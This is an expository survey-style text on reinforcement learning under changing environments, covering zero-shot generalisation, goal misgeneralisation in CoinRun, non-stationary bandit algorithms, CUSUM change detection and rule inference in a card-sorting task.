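The same event can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on what the agent observes. In a study by Alegre and colleagues, a change in traffic was largely a covariate shift for traffic-light agents that could measure the density of approaching vehicles, but closer to a concept shift for those that saw only the queues. The researchers conclude that better sensors might improve performance more than more sophisticated learning algorithms would.

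### New cards and new rules

A simple comparison separates handling new inputs from handling a new rule. Suppose a tabular agent and a network agent both practise the colour rule on 48 of the 64 cards until they make no mistakes. The experimenter holds back the other 16, chosen so that each colour-number, colour-shape and shape-number pair appears exactly once among them. Neither shape nor number predicts the correct pile in the practice set, so suppose the network has learned to match colours and ignore the rest. Both agents then stop learning and exploring, and sort all 64 cards under the colour rule and again under the number rule.

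| Test | Table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, practised cards | 1 | 1 |
| Colour rule, held-out cards | 1/4 | 1 |
| Number rule, practised cards | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Number rule, held-out cards | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The table has never updated its entries for the held-out cards, so its choices for them are no better than chance. The network sorts them all correctly by colour. When the rule changes to number, the network keeps matching colours, which is correct only for the quarter of cards whose colour and number match the same pile. Its ability to generalise to new cards does not help it with the new rule.

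It also makes the network's mistakes more consistent. Colour and number disagree on 12 of the held-out cards. The network gets all 12 wrong, while the table gets an average of three right by guessing. The network makes up those three on the other four cards, so their overall scores are equal on average.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the *generalisation gap* as the average reward in training minus the average reward in testing. On the held-out cards under the colour rule, the gap is 0.75 for the table and 0 for the network. Under the number rule, it is 0.75 for both. Kirk and colleagues warn that a gap of zero does not imply good performance, because an agent that acts at random also has one.

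### Contextual decision processes

*Zero-shot generalisation* means performing well in situations absent from training, without further training. Kirk and colleagues describe it with a *contextual Markov decision process*, a family of ordinary MDPs in which a variable called the context determines which one the agent faces. The context can determine the rewards, transitions, starting states and observations, but the set of actions stays the same. A sorting rule is a context that affects only the rewards. In a video game, the context is often the random seed used to generate a level.

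In the contextual framework, the full state is a pair (s, c), where s is the ordinary state and c is the context. Any transition that changes c has zero probability, so the context can change only between episodes, whereas in the hidden-mode model the rule can change at any step. Card sorting would fit the contextual framework if each block were a separate episode, but the agent would then know when to expect a new rule.

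To set a zero-shot problem, the researcher chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The agent trains for a limited number of steps in the training contexts and then receives the score

J(π) = E[R(π, M_c)]

where π is its policy, M_c is the decision process for context c, R is the expected total reward in one episode, and the average E runs over the test contexts. The policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. It can therefore adapt within an episode if it has a memory, but it cannot carry anything over to the next one.

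Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments usable for such tests. The starting states varied in 42 of them, the observations in 29, the rewards in 20 and the dynamics in 19. None varied the rewards alone. They explain that when rewards vary, the policy often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy could solve every context. A self-driving car, for example, has a different goal on each journey but receives the destination as an input. Benchmarks of this kind give the agent information about the goal that it would not get in a task with a hidden sorting rule.

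Some later work has the same limitation. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) hides the context from the agent, but the context changes physical properties such as gravity or friction while the reward function stays the same. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) allows both rewards and transitions to vary. Its method approximates both linearly around one training context to generate data for nearby contexts. This makes sense for a slightly heavier robot arm, but not for a rule switch from colour to number, because these are separate categories with no small step between them.

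### Evidence from Procgen and CARL

Procgen is a set of 16 arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and tested them on unseen levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

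In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, moving to the next level only after completing the current one. They became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. Their high training scores had hidden this, just as the table's perfect score on practised cards hid the fact that it had learned nothing about the others.

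Larger networks learned faster and generalised better in Procgen, while the small network often used for Atari games almost completely failed to train. Qin and colleagues saw no such benefit from larger networks in card sorting, where each rule lasted only 20 trials.

More levels help because the same way of playing works on all of them. Procgen's standard games need little or no memory, and agents with and without memory score about the same. In one game, Plunder, the colour of the ships the player must shoot can differ between levels, but a marker in the corner of the screen shows the right colour. Without that marker, Plunder would be much closer to card sorting.

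Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a collection of environments in which researchers can set the contexts directly instead of drawing a random seed. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how Benjamins and colleagues compared agents that could see the context with agents that trained on a range of contexts without seeing them. Seeing the context did not always help. This seems to conflict with Fangnon and Ramirez-Rangel's result, in which a card-sorting network improved greatly when it received the rule. The results probably differ because one policy can cope fairly well with a range of gravities or frictions, but no fixed policy sorts well under all three rules.

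Kirk and colleagues also discuss a study by Anand and colleagues that tested MuZero, which plans with a learned model, on new levels and new goals. On new levels in Procgen, it did much better than earlier methods without a model and needed less experience. The results were less impressive on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks that requires generalisation to new rewards. These results are from 2021 and from different benchmarks, so they show only that success with new levels need not carry over to new rewards.

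According to the survey, Igl and colleagues found that the shifting data in reinforcement learning leads networks to learn features that generalise poorly to new inputs, even when training performance is unaffected. To counter this, they periodically trained a new network to imitate the current one, so that the new network learned from more stable data.

### Why an unfamiliar environment calls for memory

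Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training itself creates a hidden state. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the map is the better strategy there. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If its success rate with new maps is below 95%, it should look through the windows, even though this was the worse strategy in every zoo it trained in.

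The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot's training is consistent with several ways of reading it, and the robot cannot tell which is right. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" means the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If D is the training data, each test episode is equivalent to drawing an environment M with probability P(M | D) and letting the agent see the state but not M. They prove that a policy's expected reward in this problem equals its expected reward at test time, provided the initial probabilities assigned to the environments are correct.

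In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right. It lost one point for each wrong guess. A DQN learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, so if its first guess for a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step. Two other agents did better on new pictures: one guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked down its list of likely answers. All three performed equally well on the training pictures.

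Suppose the training data make a new picture 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat. If an agent without memory guesses item i with probability q_i, and p_i is the probability that i is correct, the expected number of wrong guesses is

Σ p_i (1/q_i − 1)

Ghosh and colleagues show that this is smallest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i, which here means guessing "shirt" two-thirds of the time.

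| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | No limit, because the agent never finishes if it is a coat |
| "Shirt" or "coat" with equal probability | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" 80% of the time | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" two-thirds of the time | 0.8 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0.2 |

The last strategy needs memory, since the agent has to know it has already tried "shirt". More generally, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best test-time policy usually depends on the history of the episode, because past outcomes contain information about the hidden environment. Memory is unnecessary if one policy is best in every environment that remains possible, but a policy that is best in most but not all of them can still do very badly.

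The same reasoning applies to an agent facing an unknown sorting rule, but its uncertainty has a different source. If the robot trained in enough zoos, it would learn to read any map, and the hidden state would disappear. A card-sorting agent always needs recent feedback, because no amount of practice reveals which rule will apply after the next switch.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose ways of adding randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. A fixed exploration rate does not adjust to that uncertainty, so an epsilon-greedy agent in card sorting chooses at random as often after ten correct sorts as after ten wrong ones.

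The LEEP algorithm trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored well above PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games, and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the Maze game, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. LEEP keeps several actions possible on unfamiliar screens, but its policies have no memory, so they could not use a run of wrong answers to detect that a sorting rule had changed.

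### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new environment because it no longer acts sensibly, or because it skilfully pursues something that no longer earns reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the first a failure of capability and the second *goal misgeneralisation*. Their main example is the Procgen game CoinRun, in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

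Judged by score alone, this behaviour can look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting it, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training levels gave the agents no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because both goals always earned the same reward. The same thing would happen in card sorting if an agent practised the colour rule on only the 16 cards whose colour and number match the same pile. It could learn to sort by number without making a mistake during practice, and would then sort all of the other 48 cards wrongly.

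Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with colour and shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training had made colour more important than shape, so the preference must have come from the network or how it learned.

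In another maze, agents had to collect keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents could use only half the keys but still went out of their way to collect them all, which resembles perseveration.

More varied training can prevent the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin was somewhere new. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

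But the correct goal in CoinRun never changed. The agents learned the wrong one because their training levels were ambiguous, and a few better examples removed the ambiguity. An agent that has mastered the colour rule did learn the correct goal, but that goal stopped being correct when the rule changed. More cards under the colour rule would only strengthen the old behaviour. The agents in Qin and colleagues' experiment had not mastered any rule, so their low scores are a failure of capability rather than of goal.

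### When the agent can still learn

In most zero-shot tests, the agent has stopped learning before the environment changes. A policy with fixed weights and no memory cannot recover from a rule switch. An online learner may start just as badly, but it updates its value estimates after each wrong result. In Alegre and colleagues' traffic-light experiments, for example, agents recovered only if they kept learning.

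Engineers still have good reasons to fix the weights. Kirk and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning is often too slow or unsafe to continue in the real world, and that engineers may have to repeat expensive safety checks after every update. They regard zero-shot and continual learning as mostly complementary, because even an agent that will keep learning has to perform reasonably well when first deployed.

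A good score on unseen levels therefore does not show that an agent can recover from a change. Run and Ding recommend measuring performance over time after each shift, along with *dynamic regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with one that always knows the current rule. In a block of 20 trials under the number rule, a policy that always sorts by colour loses 15 rewards on average, while an agent that makes four mistakes before finding the rule loses four.

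Training under several rules can prepare a fixed policy for a switch, but only if the agent can identify the current rule. Without memory, even an agent trained on all three sorting rules cannot exceed the rule-blind ceiling of 56.25%. With a memory of its past cards, choices and feedback, it could usually identify the rule within a few trials. If the designers stopped giving it "right" and "wrong" as inputs after training, however, it could not infer the rule from cards and choices alone, and the ceiling would return to 56.25%.

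The training also has to resemble the changes the agent will face. An agent trained only on colour and shape may alternate between those two when the rule becomes number. And if the rule never changed within a training episode, as the contextual framework assumes, the agent has not practised abandoning a rule it has identified.

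## Forgetting faster and detecting the switch

An agent that has never been trained to abandon a rule can still adapt if its designers make it forget old rewards. It can give recent rewards more weight at every step, or it can clear its estimates on a schedule or when its results suggest that the rule has changed.

### Giving recent rewards more weight

A constant learning rate already discounts the past. If Q₀ is an option's starting value and r_k is the reward on the agent's k-th choice of it, the value after n choices is

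Q_n = (1 − α)^n Q₀ + α Σ_k (1 − α)^(n−k) r_k

Each reward loses a fraction α of its weight every time the agent chooses that option again. A high rate shortens the lag but makes the values noisier, so an adaptive learning rate tries to be high only after a switch. One simple version raises the rate when predictions fail:

α_new = (1 − η) α_old + η |δ|

Here δ is the gap between the reward and the value, and η sets how quickly the learning rate responds. This works well without noise, because the gaps shrink to nothing as the agent learns and the rate falls towards 0. If an option worth 1 then stops giving rewards, the first gap has size 1. With η = 0.5, the rate jumps to 0.5 and the value halves immediately.

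In the 80/20 reversal task, a reversal changes the size of the agent's errors much less. Even when the agent values the better option at exactly 0.8, the gap between that value and the reward is 0.2 on 80% of trials and 0.8 on the rest, an average of 0.32. Just after a reversal, the average is 0.68. The learning rate therefore never gets very low, and a reversal can only about double it. The update that Chalmers and Luczak tested is also a kind of adaptive rate, but it depends on the probability of the agent's choice instead of the size of its errors.

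Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two methods that forget with every trial, whether or not the agent chooses the option. The *discounted average* of option i at trial t is

X_t(i) = (1/N_t(i)) Σ_s g^(t−s) r_s, where N_t(i) = Σ_s g^(t−s)

Both sums run over the trials s on which the agent chose option i. The forgetting factor g lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to Q-learning's discount on future rewards. A *sliding window* forgets more abruptly, taking the plain average of the rewards that option i earned in the last τ trials and ignoring older rewards.

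If an agent keeps choosing the same option, averaging the rewards from the last 19 trials gives a value estimate as noisy as one updated with a learning rate of 0.1. If the option then stops giving rewards, the estimate with the learning rate halves in 7 trials, and the windowed average takes about 10. But after 19 trials the window contains none of the old rewards, while the other estimate is still at about 14% of its earlier value.

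Garivier and Moulines combine both averages with *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) choice. The agent picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus for uncertainty. For the sliding window, the bonus is

B √(ξ log(min(t, τ)) / N_t(i))

where B is the largest possible reward, ξ is a constant and N_t(i) is now the number of times the agent tried option i within the window. As old tries drop out of the window, N_t(i) falls and the bonus grows, until the agent tries the option again. Q-learning has no such mechanism.

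The retries use up choices that could have gone to the better option. In the 80/20 task with ξ = 0.5, and assuming the averages match the true reward rates, an agent with a window of 166 trials tries the worse option about five times per window, or on 3% of its choices. With a window of 15 trials, it needs to try the worse option about twice per window, or on 13% of its choices.

### How long the memory should be

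Garivier and Moulines prove that over T trials with Υ switches, the expected number of times a sliding-window agent picks a given option while it is not the best is at most

C(τ) × T log τ / τ + τΥ + log² τ

where C(τ) depends mainly on the gap between the options' rewards. The first term covers the repeated exploration and shrinks as the window grows. The second covers the stale trials after each switch, up to τ of them, and grows with the window. If switches come at a rate of r per trial, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of 2B√(log(1/r)/r). For the discounted average they suggest g = 1 − √r/(4B), which corresponds to a memory of about 4B/√r trials.

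Scheduled restarts handle the same trade-off more crudely. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, built a method called Rexp3 from an existing bandit algorithm, Exp3. The agent keeps a weight w_i for each of K options and chooses option i with probability

p_i = (1 − κ) w_i / Σ_j w_j + κ/K

so a fraction κ of its choices are random. After receiving reward r, it multiplies the chosen option's weight by exp(κr/(K p_i)). Dividing by p_i compensates for options that it rarely tries. After a fixed number of trials, the agent sets every weight back to 1 and starts again. Besbes and colleagues set that interval to

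(K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

V, the *total variation*, is the largest change in any option's expected reward from one trial to the next, summed over all trials. A reversal in the 80/20 task adds 0.6 to V.

The table applies the three formulas to that task, with rewards of 0 or 1.

| Block length | Sliding window | Memory of the discounted average | Restart interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 18 | 12 |
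| 100 | 43 | 40 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 166 | 126 | 157 |

The formulas keep worst-case bounds small and may not give the best settings for this task, but they give memory lengths of similar scale. When blocks are 50 times longer, the formulas make the memory only 7 to 13 times longer. In blocks of 20 trials, a 15-trial window still contains trials from the old rule for three-quarters of each block, and restarting every 12 trials often discards evidence that is still correct.

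Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that resetting, windows and discounting can all achieve the best possible growth rate of the worst-case loss for a given limit on total variation. The choice of method therefore matters less than the length of the memory, and the designer has to know how much the rewards change to set that length. The BOB algorithm in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) avoids this requirement by using a second bandit algorithm to choose the window length while it runs. In a simulation where the agents were not given the variation, BOB lost much less reward than sliding-window UCB.

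Garivier and Moulines also compared their methods with UCB-1, the standard version, which averages all past rewards. Their test had three options and 10,000 trials. Option 1 had a 50% chance of giving a reward, and option 2 had a 30% chance. Option 3 had a 40% chance, except between trials 3,000 and 5,000, when it had a 90% chance.

UCB-1 detected the improvement quickly because it had tried option 3 so seldom that the bonus was still large. After trial 5,000, however, it took a very long time to return to option 1. If it had collected rewards at 90% for 2,000 trials, option 3's plain average would need another 8,000 tries at 40% to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 trials remained. The two forgetting methods wasted much less time. This is a clear gain over a standard bandit algorithm, but the paper shows it only in graphs, and the researchers had tuned the memory lengths to the number of trials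 and switches.

### Detecting a switch from a run of errors

A forgetting agent's short memory hurts its performance even in the middle of a long block, because it discards evidence that still applies. An agent that could detect the switch could keep all its evidence until the switch happens.

Suppose an agent has learned the current sorting rule and sorts 95% of cards correctly, with the other 5% lost to exploration. If the rule changes and the agent keeps following the old one, its accuracy drops to 25%. An error is then 15 times as likely after the switch as before it, while a success is only about a quarter as likely. The agent can turn each result into a score by taking the natural logarithm of that ratio:

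- An error adds ln(0.75/0.05) = 2.71.
- A success adds ln(0.25/0.95) = −1.34.

The agent keeps a running total S and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative:

S ← max(0, S + score)

When S passes a threshold, the agent treats the rule as changed. This method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Without the floor at zero, a long run of successes would push S far below zero, and the errors after a switch would have to offset those successes before S could reach the threshold.

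With a threshold of 4.6, about ln 100, two errors in a row bring the total to 5.4 and set off the alarm. An error, a success and another error bring it to only 4.1, but one more error is then enough. Averaged over all such sequences, weighted by their probabilities, the alarm comes three trials after the switch.

The evidence builds up more slowly in the 80/20 reversal task. A loss on the favourite option is four times as likely after a reversal as before it, so each loss adds ln 4 = 1.39 and each win subtracts the same amount. Starting from zero, the agent needs four more losses than wins to pass 4.6, which takes about six trials on average.

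A lower threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. The table gives averages for both tasks when the total starts at zero.

| Threshold | Card sorting: trials to detect a switch | Card sorting: trials until a false alarm | Reversal: trials to detect a switch | Reversal: trials until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.3 | 20 | 2.8 | 30 |
| 4.6 | 3.0 | 400 | 6.1 | 560 |
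| 6.9 | 4.7 | 6,800 | 7.8 | 2,300 |

At a threshold of 2.3, a single slip in card sorting triggers the alarm, so an agent that restarts at every alarm would discard a correct rule every 20 trials. Raising the threshold from 4.6 to 6.9 delays detection by less than two trials and makes false alarms about 17 times rarer.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent loses when it restarts. In the reversal task it loses two values, which it can relearn in a few trials. A tabular card-sorting agent has to refill its whole table, making about 96 wrong guesses in the process. The higher threshold delays detection by two more trials, which loses this agent at most two rewards, so it is well worth using.

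The detector also works only if the agent has learned something. Qin and colleagues' agents sorted cards at close to 25% accuracy throughout, so a switch would have caused no drop to detect. Even for a competent agent, the behaviour that earns the most reward may not be the most informative. Padakandla and colleagues discuss earlier work showing that an agent that follows its best policy while running CUSUM detects changes late and loses reward as a result. A policy with two thresholds detected changes faster with a slight loss of reward, but it required a complete model of every environment, and its designers gave no method for choosing the thresholds.

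### Changes in options that the agent does not try

An agent can detect a new sorting rule or a reversal from its own results because the change affects the option it is already choosing, but no method can detect a change in an option the agent never tries.

Suppose option A always pays 0.5 and option B pays 0, but B may start to pay 1 at some point in the next 10,000 trials. The agent tests B once every m trials, and a single test shows what B pays now. Each test costs 0.5 while B is worthless, for a total of 0.5 × 10,000/m. If B improves just after a test, the agent misses out on 0.5 per trial for up to m trials. The combined worst-case loss is therefore about

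0.5 × (10,000/m + m)

This loss is smallest when m = 100, where it is 100 rewards. Half of it comes from testing, and the agent loses almost all of that half even if B never improves. If the agent knew the task was stationary, a single test would have been enough.

Garivier and Moulines prove a general version of this trade-off. They start from a bandit with fixed, bounded rewards, in which a policy loses an expected R rewards over T trials. They then change the task so that one of the inferior options becomes the best for a single stretch, placed at random, and afterwards returns to normal. The size of the improvement does not depend on T. As long as the policy's expected number of tries of that option is neither very small nor a large share of T, its expected loss in the changed task is at least

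C × T/R

where C depends on the rewards but not on T. A policy that loses very little when nothing changes must therefore lose a lot when something does. UCB-1 loses only on the order of log T in a stationary task, so its loss in the changed one is at least of order T/log T, which is almost proportional to the number of trials. Since R and CT/R cannot both be smaller than √(CT), no policy can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √T in both tasks.

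The sliding-window method comes close to this limit. Its loss is of order √(ΥT log T) if the designer knows T and the number of switches in advance and uses them to set the window.

An agent gives up less reward to stay ready for a switch when every switch affects the rewards it is already collecting. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) cites a bandit result in which all options change at the same time and the loss can grow only logarithmically. The paper's own method, for a control problem, checks for changes during normal operation. A well-tuned controller in that problem leaves only random noise in the output, so variation above the noise level suggests a change. Card sorting is similar, because a player who knows the rule and never explores makes no errors until the rule switches.

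When changes can stay hidden, the designer must decide how much to explore. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) proposes exploring less often over time while still giving the detector evidence, without needing to know how often changes occur. Detection methods also have a theoretical weakness, because their guarantees typically assume that the changes are detectable, as *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) points out.

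### When the rewards change by small amounts

Garivier and Moulines count switches, whatever their size. Besbes and colleagues limit the total variation V instead, so the rewards may drift, jump or do both, as often as they like. For rewards of 0 or 1, and V between 1/K and T/K, they prove that every policy has a worst-case loss of at least

C × (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

for some constant C. Rexp3 matches this rate except for a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of options, but it has to know V to set its restart interval.

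For a fixed V, a loss of order T^(2/3) is much worse than √T. The proof uses changes that are too small to learn from. Suppose there are two options, a total variation of about 1, and a million trials split into 100 batches of 10,000. In each batch, one randomly chosen option gives a reward on 51% of trials and the other on 50%. An agent cannot reliably identify the better option from 10,000 noisy rewards, so it loses on the order of 100 rewards per batch. The total loss is about 10,000, which is T^(2/3), whereas √T is only 1,000.

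In simulations with two options and smoothly changing rewards, Besbes and colleagues found that Rexp3's loss grew roughly as T^0.70 when V stayed fixed, close to the theoretical exponent of 0.67. When V grew almost in proportion to T, the loss did too.

That second case covers any task with fixed-length blocks. If the rule switches every N trials, doubling the run length doubles both the number of switches and the total variation. Setting Υ = T/N turns √(ΥT) into T/√N, so the bound on loss per trial falls only when the blocks get longer, no matter how long the agent trains.

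### Guarantees for tasks with many states

Extending these results from bandits to Markov decision processes is harder, because the transitions can change as well as the rewards. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, present a method called MASTER, which wraps around an existing learning algorithm and restarts it when its results look wrong. They state that in most settings MASTER's dynamic regret is of order

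min{ √(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) }

up to logarithmic factors and the size of the task. L is the number of stationary stretches and Δ is the total amount of change, and the agent needs to know neither. Earlier methods for these processes with fixed windows, discounts or restart intervals achieved at best L^(1/3) T^(2/3), even when they knew L. With 10 stretches and a million trials, that is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for √(LT).

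The underlying algorithm has to produce an optimistic estimate of the reward it can earn, as UCB methods and a version of Q-learning with uncertainty bonuses do. MASTER then compares actual rewards with these estimates. If the average reward falls well below them, something has probably become worse. MASTER also starts fresh copies of the algorithm at random times to find out whether a neglected policy has become better. Each copy explores everything again, and if it earns well above the lowest estimate so far, the environment must have changed.

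The copies vary in length to detect changes of different sizes, and the shortest one scheduled at any moment chooses the action. In a block of 16 rounds, for example, each slot of four rounds gets its own copy with probability 1/2, and each single round with probability 1/4. These copies are MASTER's exploration overhead, since it keeps running them even while nothing changes.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) argue in *DARLING* that the proof of this result miscalculates the probability of starting a copy, because it conditions on an event that changes that probability. They know of no way to repair the proof. If they are right, the bound may still be true, but it has no valid proof. They also calculate that in their tabular experiments, MASTER's tests could not raise an alarm within the first 10¹⁹ episodes.

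They then prove a lower limit for tabular tasks with abrupt switches. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N switches, every algorithm has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least the order of

√(S A H³ N T)

Their method, DARLING, matches this up to logarithmic factors without knowing N. At regular intervals, it interrupts the learning algorithm for a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. It uses the results only to look for changes in the rewards and transitions, and restarts the learning algorithm when it finds one. The proof assumes that random actions reach every state often enough and that switches are far enough apart for the agent to detect each one.

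DARLING detects the switch with a *generalised likelihood ratio* test, which does not require the success rates before and after the switch. For every possible switching point, the test compares how well a single average fits all the data with how well two averages fit, one for the data before that point and one for the data after. This flexibility makes detection slower. With the threshold from the DARLING experiments, an agent that had sorted 100 cards at 95% accuracy would need about ten trials at 25% to detect the change, compared with three for the CUSUM detector that is given both rates.

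Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on 10 simulated tasks, each 50,000 episodes long, with up to 659 switches on average. It earned more reward than all the other methods tested, even though most of the tests violated the assumptions of the proof. The paper shows the gains only in graphs, and it compares DARLING with other methods for changing environments, not with plain Q-learning.

None of this would help much with Qin and colleagues' card-sorting task. It has 64 states, four actions and one step per episode, so with a switch every 20 trials, √(SAH³NT) is about 3.6T. The agent can earn at most T rewards, so a bound this large guarantees nothing. Even with a switch every 1,000 trials, the bound is about half of the available reward. In its basic form, DARLING would also monitor 256 separate streams of rewards, one for each card and pile, and 20 trials give an average of less than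 a tenth of an observation per stream. The CUSUM detector can detect a new sorting rule in three trials only because it pools the results from all the cards.

### Learning the new rule from nothing

Fast detection helps an agent little if it must then start again with an empty table. In card sorting, an agent that detects the switch three trials late loses about two rewards to the delay, far fewer than it loses while refilling the table. A block of 20 trials ends long before the table is full again.

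Windows and discounting have the same limitation, since they discard old evidence whether or not the old rule will return.

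## Remembering the rules and inferring which one applies

An agent that remembers what it learned about each rule doesn't have to relearn an old rule when it comes back. It only has to work out which stored rule now applies, and in card sorting that takes very little evidence.

### Ruling out the old rule

Suppose an agent knows that the rule is always colour, shape or number, that each rule stays in force for a while, and that the feedback is never wrong. It is sorting by colour when the rule switches to shape. On a quarter of cards, colour and shape match the same pile, so the agent is still right and gets no evidence of the switch. On any other card it makes an error, which is enough to rule out colour.

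The same error sometimes rules out number too. If the card shows one red star and the agent puts it with the red triangle, that pile matches the card in both colour and number. "Wrong" therefore eliminates both rules and leaves only shape. This happens with probability 1/4. Otherwise shape and number both remain possible, and the agent has to guess the next time they point to different piles. Half of these guesses are wrong, but either answer reveals the rule. The average number of errors per switch is

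1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 1.375

That gives an accuracy of about 93% in blocks of 20 trials. The agent identifies the new rule after an average of 2.3 trials. Most of its errors occur because it gets no signal that the rule has changed. If a bell rang at every switch, the agent would abandon the colour rule immediately, make 0.5 errors per switch and reach 97.5% accuracy.

This agent starts with four pieces of information that the Q-learning agents in the card-sorting experiment did not have:

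- It can compare a card with a pile by colour, shape and number, so a result for one card tells it something about all 64.
- It has a complete list of the possible rules.
- It knows that the feedback contains no noise, so it can treat a single error as proof.
- It knows that the rule can switch, so it treats an error as evidence about the rule and not as one more outcome to average in.

Knowing when the rule switched would not have helped much on its own, since a table-based agent stays near chance in short blocks even with a signal at every switch. Applying each result to all the cards improves performance much more.

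With noisy feedback, a single loss doesn't show that the rule has changed, so the agent has to keep a probability for each rule. Suppose the 80/20 reversal task has a 1 in 40 chance of a reversal before each trial. After a run of wins on option A, an agent that knows these figures is 97% sure that A is still better. One loss lowers this to 86%, a second to 60% and a third to 29%, so the agent switches to B after the third. A Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and values settled at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B would need 14 losses in a row to switch.

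The inferring agent also switches to B without having tried it since the reversal. It treats a loss on A as evidence for B, because B improves whenever A gets worse. A Q-learning agent has to wait until it happens to try B while exploring.

### Card sorting as a set of equations

Qin and colleagues designed an algorithm that finds the rule by solving equations. It describes each card with a matrix that shows which attributes match which pile. For the card with two blue triangles, the matrix is:

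| Pile | Shape | Number | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two green stars | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three yellow crosses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four blue balls | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule is a list of three numbers, one for each column. The colour rule is (0, 0, 1). Multiplying each pile's row by these numbers and adding up the results gives the pile's reward. Under the colour rule, the reward is 1 for the blue balls and 0 for the others.

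The agent does not know the three numbers, but every trial gives it an equation. If it puts the two blue triangles with the blue balls and receives a reward, the colour entry must be 1. If it puts a single green triangle with the red triangle and receives a reward, the shape and number entries must add up to 1. Write z for the row of the pile that the agent chose and y for the reward. The least-squares estimate of the rule is then

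B = (Σ z zᵀ)⁻¹ Σ z y

where both sums run over the trials since the switch. The formula works once the agent has three equations that do not repeat each other, so it needs at least three trials. Elimination can be quicker because it uses the fact that exactly one entry is 1, which the formula ignores.

The choice of piles also matters. An agent that picked piles at random while collecting its equations would often choose one that didn't match the card in any way, which gives no information, so it would need about 7.5 trials on average to collect them. Even if it knew when each block began, it would score only about 0.7 in blocks of 20 trials.

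### Learning what a group of tasks has in common

The card-sorting agent applies a more general idea. In the general problem, an agent faces a series of tasks, and d unknown numbers determine the rewards in each. One example in Qin and colleagues' longer paper is a music recommendation service. Each listener is a task, and listeners who are active at the same time of day have similar tastes. If a small number r of underlying preferences accounts for all the listeners in a group, the agent can learn these preferences once and then needs to learn only r numbers, instead of d, for each new listener.

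In the first few tasks, the agent explores all d directions, which takes about d√N of the N rounds in each task. It then combines its estimates from these tasks to find the r directions they share, and explores only those in later tasks, which takes about r√N rounds per task. With d = 50, r = 3 and N = 10,000, exploration drops from about 5,000 rounds per task to 300. The agent keeps returning to full exploration to improve its estimate of the shared directions, but in a shrinking fraction of tasks.

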